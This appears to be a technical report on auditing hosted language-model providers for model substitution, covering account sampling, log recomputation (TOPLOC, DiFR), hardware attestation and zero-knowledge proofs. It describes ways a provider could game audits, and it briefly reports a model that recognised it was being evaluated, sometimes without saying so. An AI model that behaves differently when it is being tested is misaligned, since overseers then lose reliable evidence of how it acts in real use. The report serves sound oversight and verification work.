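The permutation test has to shuffle whole accounts, not individual answers. If the provider has put one account in an experiment, all of that account's answers may be unusual, and counting them separately would overstate the evidence. With three accounts in each group, there are only 20 ways to divide the six. Swapping the two groups gives a gap of the same size, so at least two of the 20 divisions tie for the largest gap, and the p-value can't be lower than 10%. With four accounts in each group, there are 70 ways, and the lowest possible p-value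 is 2.9%.

Detecting a moderate difference takes many more accounts. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of accounts in each group that get a wrong answer, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 5% and 0.84 to a power of 80%. For rates of 10% and 20%, n is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 accounts per group. Distinguishing 10% from 12% would take about 3,800 per group.

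Asking more questions from fewer accounts is a poor substitute for using more accounts, because answers from one account tend to resemble each other. If their correlation is ρ, then m answers from each of n accounts give only as much information as nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent answers. With a correlation of 0.3, 200 answers, ten from each of 20 accounts, give as much information as about 54 independent ones.

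A one-month audit using 400 paid accounts at $20 a month would cost $8,000. OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT also prohibit automated data extraction, so the company could close the accounts partway through. An auditor can ask for permission, but the provider would then know which accounts to treat well.

The design works only if the auditor knows roughly what to vary. If a provider slants its answers for 1% of accounts, chosen by an unknown rule, an auditor needs about 300 randomly chosen accounts to have a 95% chance of including at least one that is affected. If the provider does this to only one account in a million, no realistic number of accounts is enough. A public commitment that bound every user to the same version would deal with some of these cases without sampling.

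### Providers that recognise auditors

Volkswagen is the best-known example of a company that behaved well only when tested. Its diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Regulators had run the test for years without noticing the discrepancy. Researchers at West Virginia University found it by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

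A chatbot provider could do something similar if audit requests look unusual or come from known accounts. Suppose the provider recognises a share r of an auditor's requests and answers those with the advertised model. If it substitutes a cheaper model for a share ε of everything else, only ε(1 − r) of the audit requests reach the substitute. In the earlier example, the auditor needed about 60 requests to detect a reseller that diverted a tenth of its traffic. If the reseller recognises nine out of ten audit requests, the auditor needs about 600, and if it recognises all of them, no number of requests will reveal the substitution.

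Asking the provider to explain its decisions doesn't solve the problem, because it can lie. Le Merrer and Trédan (2020), in *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem*, compared an online service to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away for a forbidden reason and blames their shoes. They proved that a service can always construct a false but consistent explanation for a single decision. Comparing several explanations might expose a contradiction, but they found that this was unlikely in practice.

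Carefully chosen questions have limits too. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Godinot and colleagues studied audits of properties such as whether two groups get favourable decisions equally often. They assumed that a platform must stand by the answers it gave the auditor but may change all the others. They proved that if the platform's model is flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing questions can beat a random sample. Such a model can keep its answers to the auditor's questions while changing its answers everywhere else, so the auditor can't infer the rest from the recorded answers. This is discouraging for audits of large language models, which are very flexible, but the result concerns deliberate manipulation, not ordinary faults.

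The model may also behave differently when it seems to be under test, even if the provider doesn't intend this. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, and found significant rates at which the model was aware of being evaluated, sometimes without saying so. An audit that looks artificial could therefore get unrepresentative answers even from an honest provider.

### Ordinary questions and donated logs

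Test questions that resemble normal use are harder for the provider or the model to recognize. The rank test and API-TAIL both use such questions. A cheating provider would have to treat many ordinary customers honestly to be sure of treating the auditor honestly, and it would lose much of the saving. The auditor should also use accounts with normal histories, because a new account that asks 200 unrelated questions in an hour stands out even if each question sounds natural.

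Logs donated by real users come closer to Volkswagen's road test. The users weren't auditing the provider when they had these conversations, so it had no reason to single them out. An auditor can resend the donated questions from an audit account and check whether the users' original answers look typical of the new ones. If they consistently don't, the provider may be treating users and auditors differently, though a saved memory, an update since the original conversation or a different plan could also explain it. The auditor therefore needs the date, model, plan and settings for each log, and should repeat the questions as soon as possible.

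People who think a model has mistreated them are more likely to donate their logs, so donated logs are not a random sample. Donors could also edit a log before handing it over. A log normally contains only one answer to each question, so the auditor needs many logs to tell whether users are treated differently or the answers vary by chance.

The greater drawback is the loss of privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and often include details about others who never agreed to take part. Eloundou and colleagues had a language model analyse private chats after removing personal details, published only general statistics from them, and took their published examples from two public datasets. An outside auditor could take similar precautions, but removing details can damage the evidence. For example, removing Ohio from the tenant's log may be enough to change the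 answer when the question is repeated.

Volunteers can keep their other conversations private by asking an agreed question from their own accounts, which have real histories, and sharing only the answer with the auditor. But the provider could notice hundreds of people sending the same sentence on the same evening, so the volunteers would need to put the question in their own words. The different wordings add variation to the answers, so the auditor needs more volunteers.

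## Checking logged answers by running the model again

In recomputation, the provider logs every answer, and a checker who has the model's weights later picks some at random and reruns the model on the same requests. Because the checker picks them after the answers have gone out, the provider can't give audited requests special treatment. If a logged answer came from a smaller model, quantized weights or a system prompt missing from the log, the rerun will usually produce a different result. Unlike tests that compare an endpoint with a trusted copy from outside, this method needs the provider's cooperation.

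### Committing to the log first

The provider has to commit to its log before anyone knows which answers the checker will choose. Otherwise it could wait for the choice, run the advertised model on only those requests and submit the new results. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) criticises an earlier scheme, SVIP, for this weakness. Under SVIP, the provider computes its evidence on demand, after serving the user, so it could serve users with a cheap model and run the advertised one only to produce evidence.

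A Merkle tree keeps the commitment short. The provider hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single value, the root, remains. Changing any record would change the root. The provider can prove that a log of a million answers includes a given record by supplying 20 hashes, or about 640 bytes.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) addresses a related problem, checking a company that a client has hired to fine-tune a model. The client and the company first sign and publish the settings. The company commits to each training step as it goes and then seals the record. Only after that does a public beacon, which publishes unpredictable random numbers, determine which steps the checker reruns, so neither side can choose the sample. The beacon is still only a design, and the tested version drew its random numbers locally.

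In *IMMACULATE*, the auditor poses as an ordinary user. With every answer, the server returns a commitment to the scores the model gave to possible tokens. The provider keeps the scores in its records, where they take up about 1 kilobyte per token. The auditor then reveals who they are and demands proof that the answer was computed properly. The provider can't change the scores at that point because it has already committed to them.

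### Who holds the weights

Anyone with enough hardware can rerun an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model can check its own traffic, but outsiders can check it only if the developer shares the weights or lets them work on its premises.

A developer could give the checker different weights from the ones it advertises. *IMMACULATE* therefore has the developer publish a hash of the weights at launch. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, and no other weights would match it. It shows that these are the weights the developer evaluated for safety only if the evaluators recorded the same hash.

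Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because a model generates one token at a time, while the checker already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens in one pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual gain in throughput at three to five times, while *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports checks up to 100 times faster than generation. The gain probably depends heavily on how efficiently the original server ran.

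### One question, 80 answers

The simplest check would be to rerun a request and see whether the answer is identical, but an honest provider can fail this check. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, reports that Qwen3-235B produced 80 different answers when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 had Feynman born in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

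Researchers traced the variation between repeated runs of a model to batching. The software splits up sums differently depending on how many requests the server is processing together, which changes the rounding. A common explanation had been that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of the additions. But when the researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. A checker can't reproduce the effect of batching without a record of the batch size.

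The researchers replaced the relevant kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, with batch-invariant ones that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The new kernels were slower. In a test, 1,000 requests to the smaller Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement.

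### Exact reruns since then

Developers of serving software quickly adopted the idea. In the same month, LMSYS announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used serving package, in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). vLLM added a batch-invariant mode, and DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for its V4 models.

These modes don't yet guarantee an exact rerun. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) made the comparison a checker has to make, between the scores a model gives while writing an answer and those it gives when it reads the finished answer in one pass. In one configuration of vLLM's batch-invariant mode, the scores matched in all 384 cases for Llama 3.1 8B but in only 5 of 384 for Gemma 3 4B. A mismatch could be as small as one bit in one score, so the chosen token would often have been the same. With the team's own software,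 Vosti, the scores matched in every test on seven models. Vosti generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, though more slowly than ordinary vLLM.

Lower throughput has discouraged providers from using such modes for all users. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch of 11 needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and throughput fell by 56%. By August 2026, *CoRun* had achieved 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant software by keeping the optimised kernels and controlling the size of the batches those kernels receive.

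A rerun can also fail to match the logged answer because it uses different hardware. In tests for *EigenAI* (2026), outputs always matched on different machines with the same type of GPU and never matched between Nvidia's A100 and H100. A checker without the provider's type of chip can imitate that chip's rounding in software. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) exactly reproduced the matrix multiplications of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) did so for a complete pass through a small model, Qwen3-4B.

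Cankaya also found that slower kernels are usually unnecessary. Ordinary serving software gives identical results if the checker knows the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the provider split the model across GPUs, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step. The checker can then use rounding as evidence, because an undeclared change of chip or software would usually alter the last digits. However, some kernels for quantized weights add numbers in an unpredictable order, which made Kimi K2 Thinking's results vary. Cankaya's emulator also doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, the design that most frontier models use.

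A provider could avoid rounding differences by calculating in whole numbers, as *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) proposes. The results only approximate those of the original model, so customers would in effect get a quantized version.

### TOPLOC

Two methods from 2025 allow for rounding noise and check for differences too large to come from it. TOPLOC, by Ong and colleagues, uses the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates to produce each token. Even for Llama 3.1 8B, storing all 4,096 activations in the final layer would take about 8 kilobytes per token, so TOPLOC keeps only the positions and values of the 128 largest and compresses them. Karvonen and colleagues put the storage for such methods at roughly 5 to 20 bytes per token. The checker runs the logged text through the model and sees whether the same activations are large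 and have similar values. Rounding changes them slightly, while a different model produces a different pattern.

*INTELLECT-2* describes TOPLOC in real use. To train a model, the project paid people to generate answers on computers they controlled. It used TOPLOC to check a random selection of the answers and penalised anyone whose work failed, which gave contributors a reason to do all their work honestly.

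As published, TOPLOC uses one threshold for all models, which Karvonen and colleagues found too coarse to detect quantization. It also confirms only that the advertised model processed the text, not that it generated it. A provider could generate the answer with a cheaper model, then run the advertised one over it once to produce valid activations. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this extra pass would cancel the savings, but that seems overstated, since they also estimate that processing existing text is three to five times as efficient as generating it.

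### DiFR

DiFR checks the writing itself by fixing the randomness. Serving software such as vLLM picks a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total:

total = score + T × noise

T is the temperature. The noise comes from a seed, a number that always generates the same random sequence, so a checker with the seed can work out which token the model should have picked.

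In the deposit example, the log probabilities of "No", "It" and "Yes" were −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61, and they can serve as the scores. If T is 1 and the seed gives noise of 0.2, 1.1 and 0.3, the totals are −0.49, −0.10 and −1.31, so the answer should begin with "It". An answer that begins with "No" is wrong by 0.39, the gap between its total and the highest one. Without the seed, "No" would look normal, since the model begins with it half the time. Rounding can change the choice only when two totals are almost equal, so an honest provider's errors are rare and mostly small. The checker caps extreme gaps, then averages the gaps over many tokens.

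Karvonen and colleagues tested this version, Token-DiFR, on three small models. More than 98% of an honest provider's tokens matched the checker's exactly. The method detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens. It needed about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the conversation (its KV cache) in 8 bits. Subtle changes take more tokens to detect because a slightly altered model usually picks the same token as the original. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was hard to detect even after 10,000 tokens when the honest comparison runs came from several types of GPU, but not when the checker used the same setup as the provider.

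Checking answers with the seed can also catch a provider that runs 4-bit weights and adjusts the temperature until its answers are, on average, as predictable as the original model's. A test based on predictability alone failed to detect the weights after this adjustment, but Token-DiFR, which uses the seed, detected them. The customer should choose the seed, because the provider could otherwise try several and keep one that gives favorable results.

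A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares activations and doesn't need the seed. It multiplies them by a random matrix that both sides know, which shrinks thousands of numbers to a handful while roughly preserving the distances between activations. It detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. The table gives the storage it needed to detect an 8-bit KV cache with an AUC of 0.999, counting only false-alarm rates below 1%. For this comparison the team calibrated TOPLOC separately for each model, which made it much more sensitive than it is with its usual single threshold.

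| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR, bytes per token | TOPLOC, bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, same type of GPU | 0.312 | 0.625 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same type of GPU | 0.281 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, different types of GPU | 7.25 | 32 |

Like TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR can't show where the text came from, so the DiFR paper recommends using both versions of DiFR when the stakes are high. The paper doesn't test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Providers that use this method would have to log how they arrived at each token.

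Sampling is not random at temperature zero, so an auditor can use Token-DiFR on open-weight models without a seed. In November 2025 the Token-DiFR team tested five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B this way. Answers from Groq and SiliconFlow were consistent with the precision each advertised. Answers from the other three diverged more, and two of those hosts, Cerebras and DeepInfra, turned out to be using an older prompt format with an older system prompt. A cheating host could pass this test by running the advertised model only for requests at temperature zero.

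### How many answers to check

If a provider substituted 1% of the answers in its log, the chance that 300 random checks all miss them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, whether the log holds a million answers or a billion. If the provider substituted only 0.1%, the checker needs about 3,000 checks to get roughly the same chance.

Cankaya estimates the processors needed to run 3,200 checks a day, at about 6,000 tokens per check, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The arithmetic alone would occupy about three large server processors, and imitating a GPU's rounding would take at least ten times as many. About 30 processors is a small expense for a company that serves trillions of tokens.

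These figures assume that every check is correct. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per answer, 300 checks of an honest provider produce about three false alarms, as many as a 1% substitution would add. Exact reruns help because an honest answer matches. When reruns aren't exact, the checker needs a stricter threshold or a second, more precise test for the answers that fail. *VeriLLM* (2025) takes the second approach, using zero-knowledge proofs to settle disputes that rerunning can't resolve.

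Random checks would rarely include a single steered account. But if users can request a rerun of their own answers, a person who suspects steering needs only one check, provided the log contains the answers they received.

### Missing records and trusted checkers

A provider could leave the substituted answers out of the log. *Inference Receipts*, by Invariant Systems, describes low-overhead records that tie each answer to a model and its settings, but assumes that the issuer produces them faithfully. A stronger arrangement would give users a signed receipt with each answer, and their software could later request the hashes that link the receipt to the published root. If the provider can't supply them, the receipt is evidence that it dropped the record. The provider must also publish the root where everyone sees the same one, or it could show users one log and the checker another.

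The log has to contain everything the model received, including the system prompt and any memories. A rerun will reveal whether the provider used a prompt it didn't log. The checker also has to read the logged prompts, because a rerun won't detect a manipulative prompt that the provider logged accurately.

Checking logged answers by rerunning the model means reading private conversations. If the checker asked users for consent in advance, the provider would know whose answers might be checked and could treat those users better. The checker could instead ask after drawing the sample, but refusals would leave gaps in it. Deleting old conversations protects privacy, but the checker can't rerun the model from the hashes that remain.

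The checker could also leak the weights or approve false answers to help the provider. *VeriLLM* uses several checkers and needs only one to be honest, since that one can prove a mismatch to everyone else. This works well for open-weight models, but the developer of a closed model would have to trust each additional checker with its weights.

Few providers seem ready for these checks. *LLM-42* describes repeatable inference as largely confined to debugging and verification. CommitLLM, a protocol designed by researchers at the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, should be easier to adopt because it leaves a provider's normal GPU serving in place, but it covers only open-weight models.

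## Attested inference in secure hardware

In attested inference, the provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that the machine's owner can't read or alter through ordinary software. The processor signs a statement identifying what is running there, and this evidence is available before the user sends a question. Unlike rerunning logged answers, attestation doesn't require the checker to have the model's weights or read users' conversations. Companies mostly buy this technology, known as confidential computing, to keep data secret, but the signed statement also makes it harder to swap the software unnoticed.

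### How a phone checks a server

Suppose the tenant's phone sends the question about the deposit to an attested service.

1. When the server starts, its processor hashes each piece of software before running it, from the firmware up to the program that serves the model. It combines the hashes into one value, the measurement.
2. The serving program creates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays in the protected area, can decrypt it.
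3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and a hash of the public key. A certificate from the chip maker confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip.
4. The phone checks the signature and the certificate, then looks for the measurement in a public log of software releases. If the measurement isn't there, the phone sends nothing.
5. The phone encrypts the question so that only the holder of the private key can read it, and the server returns the answer over the same protected connection.

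The measurement grows by one step for each component c:

m′ = H(m ‖ H(c))

Here m is the measurement so far, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Changing any component, or the order in which the components load, changes the final measurement.

Including the public key in the report stops a provider from showing the phone a genuine report from one server and having another server answer the question. The other server can't decrypt it. This also blocks partial substitution, such as diverting a tenth of requests to other servers. The measured program could still pass the decrypted question to another machine, so somebody has to read the program and confirm that it doesn't.

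As in recomputation, the log is usually a Merkle tree that has to be the same for everyone, so the provider can't remove a release after using it or list a special one for one person's phone. A log entry shows only that the provider published a hash. To check what the software does, outsiders need the software itself, preferably as source code with a reproducible build, meaning anyone who compiles the source gets a file with the same hash. If they have only the compiled program, they have to reverse-engineer it.

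A provider's phone app or web page could skip the attestation checks and still display a padlock. In *Verifiable, private AI*, Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced an open-source Google Cloud toolkit that developers can build into their apps to set up an attested connection before sending a prompt. Anyone can read the toolkit's code, but users still have to trust the app that contains it.

### Weights and prompts that load later

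The measurement covers only what the processor hashed at startup. A model's weights often load afterwards, because they can take up hundreds of gigabytes and the provider may want to use the same serving software for several models. If the program accepts any weights file, the attestation identifies the program but not the weights, so it will be identical for a 70-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter one.

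To close this gap, the provider can write the expected hash of the weights into the measured software, which then hashes the weights and rejects any that don't match. Alternatively, the software can hash whatever it loads and put the result in the report for the processor to sign.

Cai and colleagues describe an endpoint that checks the weights' hash whenever it loads a model by name. The processor measured the core of the operating system but not the files on disk, so they added a small program to the measured part to verify the disk before anything on it runs. Their design requires the serving software to be open source but allows the weights to stay secret. Anyone can calculate the right hash for an open-weight model, but users of a closed model can check only that its name always goes with the same hash.

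The hash is still useful because a user who saves it in March can check in April whether the weights have changed, without sending hundreds of test questions.

The attestation must also cover the system prompt. If a server outside the protected area adds the prompt and passes the combined text in, an edit like those made to Grok's instructions in 2025 won't change the attestation. The provider can put the fixed prompt in the measured software, or the program can sign a hash of the full text with each answer. Sampling settings, answer filters and small trained adjustments to the weights can also change undetected if they are added after the measurement. If a router chooses between models, the signed answer must also include the hash of the model that produced it.

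Full attestation would have detected some of the incidents described earlier. The retrained GPT-4o of April 2025 would have had a new weights hash, and OpenAI's Sunday-night edit to its instructions would have changed the prompt hash. Anthropic's compiler fault that summer could still have gone undetected. If Anthropic had published the faulty build in a log, users' devices would have accepted it because the servers would have been running the published software.

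### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the largest system of this kind with a public log. Apple devices use it for tasks too demanding for their on-device models, such as summarising an email. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the original 2024 design, in which a device encrypts its request only for servers whose measurements match a release in the log.

Outsiders can inspect much of this software. Apple promised to publish the compiled version of every production release within 90 days of logging it, along with the source code of some security-critical parts. A release could therefore be in use for almost three months before researchers can inspect it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking the log and for running a release on a Mac with demonstration models in place of the real ones.

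The model itself is harder to identify. Apple protects model files against tampering in the same way as code, and each request specifies a model. But Apple's promise to publish measurements covers code, and outsiders don't have the production weights. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, the security guide's list of contents also includes settings and files that Apple can send to a server after it has started. If Apple sent a prompt or a set of weights this way, the measured software would need to check its hash.

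Apple offers no general interface to its Private Cloud Compute model, so Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, switched off a security protection on a Mac to send the model their own questions. They concluded that the same model had answered from December 2025 to early March 2026, even though a new one had been announced in January. They could have looked this up if each model had a public hash.

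The team also found that devices do use the protocol Apple describes, but that the live service differed from the published source code. In that code, the server checks the signature on a token that shows the device may use the service, but the live server accepted tokens whose signatures the team had overwritten with zeros. This fault doesn't affect which model answers, and Apple may have just switched the check off. Still, it shows that reading the source isn't enough to establish what the live service runs, especially since outsiders can't reproduce the builds. Users also can't learn from attestation when they are using the cloud model. Dittmar and colleagues found that the device decides in the background whether to use it, although users can look up past cloud requests in a log on the device.

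Apple's privacy measures also help auditors. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address, and the tokens are meant not to reveal whose device sent the request. A provider that doesn't know who is asking will find it hard to give an auditor better answers or to steer one chosen user, unless the text of the request identifies the person. However, Dittmar and colleagues found that the tokens contain a value that could let a server link requests from the same device. Even with this weakness, the measures make it harder to treat particular users differently, a practice that audits using hundreds of matched accounts can only sample.

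In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres for its most demanding features. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the servers there combine NVIDIA GPUs with Intel processors and a Google security chip, and Apple devices trust only software that Apple has approved. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google built open-source software for the host machines, so that outsiders can inspect that layer too. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a preview that summer.

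### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's system, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models for features on phones. It performs genuine attestation, but Google does most of the checking internally.

Google hired the security company NCC Group for 100 person-days of review. The resulting report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), traces the chain of trust. The phone's software contains a public key. Google's internal key store uses the matching private key only for a server with a valid authorisation, which another internal system, Borg Prime, issues after checking the server's attestation. The phone therefore relies on Google to check Google's own servers.

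NCC Group judged that this protects users well against a rogue employee, but pointed out that Google as a whole could make Borg Prime authorise a modified server. That risk is reasonable to accept if the worry is data theft by insiders, but a user who wants to check whether Google serves what it advertises needs to rule it out.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says the company publishes hashes of the server programs before using them. A hash alone doesn't let anyone read a program. At the time of the review, only Google and auditors it admitted to its systems could verify the components. Anderson and colleagues also warned that some security-relevant settings might not be in the log. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

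The first release also did not publicly identify the model. Google promised "the latest Gemini models" and described hashes of programs but not of weights. Another set of servers filters the answers for policy violations and copyrighted material, so a hash of the weights would not cover everything that determines an answer.

### Services built on NVIDIA's hardware

Most companies don't design their own chips, and many use NVIDIA's. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs extend the main processor's protected area to include the GPU. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* explains that hardware isolates part of the GPU's memory and that the main processor encrypts data before sending it to the GPU. NVIDIA supplies only the components, so the company that builds the service determines whether outsiders can inspect the software or identify the model.

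The usual arrangement protects a model's owner from the company that runs the machines. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* describes keeping the weights encrypted and giving a server the key only after it passes attestation. The owner can then be confident that approved software is handling the weights. This does little for a user who distrusts the owner, because the owner could approve different software or supply the key to a cheaper model. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a malicious software image from the model provider among the threats that the technology doesn't stop. To guard against that threat, users need the software to be public and the signed report to include a hash of the weights.

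Cohere, which develops its own models, sells an attested service called Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the customer's connection fails if anyone, including an insider at Cohere, has replaced the code that runs the model. That is more than most developers offer, but this check identifies the model only if the approved code contains or reports a hash of the weights.

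The larger developers have moved more slowly. Anthropic has published a paper with the security company Irregular on the design of such systems, but the paper doesn't give customers a way to check what they are served. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a December 2025 LessWrong post, estimated about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. Even if they do, a service built for privacy might not show users which weights it runs.

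Smaller providers can already rent the secure hardware they need. Google Cloud offers protected machines with NVIDIA GPUs, and Lugani and Narjala report that customers of one of its services can have Intel verify the attestation instead of Google. Intel is independent of Google, but when the machine uses an Intel processor, the verifier is also the chip maker. *OpenPcc* (2026) proposes an open design for private model serving on widely available hardware, which would spare each provider from designing its own.

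### What attestation costs

Cai and colleagues measured the cost on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU running Llama 3 8B under vLLM, with and without the protection.

| Measure | Requests at once | Unprotected | Protected | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.2% longer |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.2% longer |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.4% fewer |
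| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.9% fewer |

The last row matters most to providers because they serve many users at once and charge by the token. A loss of 3% is small compared with the savings from quantization, and users wouldn't notice an extra 11 milliseconds before the first word.

These results may not hold for large services. Going from 1 request to 64 raised the unprotected server's output only about eightfold, so something other than the GPU may have been limiting it and hiding part of the overhead of protection. The test also used a small model on one GPU. A large model has to send data constantly between many GPUs, and protecting those connections could add more overhead.

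Besides accepting the computing overhead, a provider has to publish its serving software, or at least let someone inspect it, and add a log entry for every update. A company that changes its software several times a day would produce many new measurements, most of them reflecting harmless changes, and users would need some explanation of each one to know which mattered.

### Trust in the chip and the building

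Attestation replaces trust in the provider's word with trust in the chip maker, which could sign a false report or design a chip that does. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem because they don't need a trusted chip. Having to trust the chip maker is most serious when one company has several roles. Apple makes the chips and software for the servers in its own data centres, as well as the phones that check them. Google also designs the processors that run its Gemini models. A public log still helps here, because a company that wanted to cheat would have to publish the dishonest release or forge its attestations, and it couldn't plausibly call either an accident.

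Using chips from several makers reduces the risk of a false attestation. For components in Google's data centres that could leak user data, Apple bases its attestation on at least two security chips or processors from independent vendors, so more than one would have to fail to produce a false report.

Physical attacks are a more practical concern. In 2025 several research teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from some of these processors and forge attestations. Vendors have mostly responded by declaring such attacks out of scope. NVIDIA excludes them from its protection, and Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* lists attacks that need deep physical access among the remaining risks.

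That position makes sense for a bank that rents machines from a reputable cloud company, whose staff have little reason to attack their own hardware. It is less reassuring to a user who suspects the provider, because a provider with its own data centre has the access it needs to attack the hardware. It could then forge an attestation that it runs the advertised model while running another. A provider that rents its machines would need the cloud company's help, so an auditor has good reason to prefer that arrangement.

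Apple has gone further than most, planning from the start for attackers who could reach its servers. It takes detailed images of each server's components before sealing it, fits a switch that detects tampering, and has an outside observer monitor further checks when the server reaches the data centre. For the machines at Google, Apple records every piece of hardware in the system in a ledger that nobody can edit unnoticed, so a forged attestation from a machine outside the ledger should fail. These measures make an attack by an outsider or a few employees much harder, but everyone else still depends on Apple and its partners to carry out the measures honestly.

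### Tying an evaluation to the model in use

Even a perfect attestation gives the user only a hash, which doesn't show how the model behaves. A model that gives tenants dangerous legal advice has an equally valid hash. The hash helps a user judge the model's behavior only when somebody has tested the same weights and published the results.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes using protected hardware both to test a model and to serve it later. The developer sends encrypted weights to the hardware, and an auditor sends an encrypted set of test questions and the code to score the answers. Neither sees the other's material, so the developer can't train the model on the questions and the auditor can't copy the weights. The hardware runs the test and signs a record linking the score to hashes of the weights and the test. The record goes into a public log.

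When the developer later offers the model to users, the server fetches that record and includes it in its own attestation. It then hashes the weights it has received and stops if the hash doesn't match. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the weights, the audit score, the user's question and the answer. A tenant who got harmful advice could take this statement to a regulator as evidence that the audited model had produced it. The scheme would also catch an honest mistake, such as deploying the wrong version.

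The team built a prototype with Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's protected servers, which had no GPU, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Protected processor, 4 cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Unprotected processor, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Unprotected processor, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| Unprotected GPU | 202 | $0.12 |

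At these prices, the protected version costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper reports 21.7 times, but that figure matches the unprotected four-core processor. Most of the extra cost comes from working without a GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours on the protected processor and eight minutes on the GPU. For a one-off audit, $5.80 is trivial, but no provider could serve customers at that speed. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times with protected GPUs, and Cai and colleagues' measurements suggest it could be far lower.

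The lack of memory and speed also forced the team to quantize the model to 4 bits. The quantized model scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version on the GPU, although the two setups also differed in how much text the model could take in. The proposal lets a developer audit a quantized copy, prove that it came from the original weights and then serve the original. This weakens the intended link between the audit and the served model, because the audited copy behaves somewhat differently. With protected GPUs, an auditor could test the same version that users get, at least for models that fit on the hardware.

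An audit would also need to cover the system prompt. If auditors test the model alone and the provider later adds instructions to flatter users or favour a sponsor, the weights will still match and the old score will still appear beside every answer. Auditors could avoid this by testing the model with the prompt and including the prompt's hash in the record. The provider would then need a new audit whenever it edited the prompt, which would cause the same delays as confidential inspection before release.

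## Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof of inference relies on mathematics, so users don't have to trust the company that made the chip, as they do with attestation. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights and sends a proof with its answer. The proof is a file that anyone can check on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights. A valid proof establishes, with a negligible chance of error, that the output follows from the input and from weights matching the commitment.

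In November 2026 Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. Such systems have become much faster since 2024, but generating a proof still takes roughly 40 to 100 times as long as producing the response.

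### Committing to the weights and converting them to whole numbers

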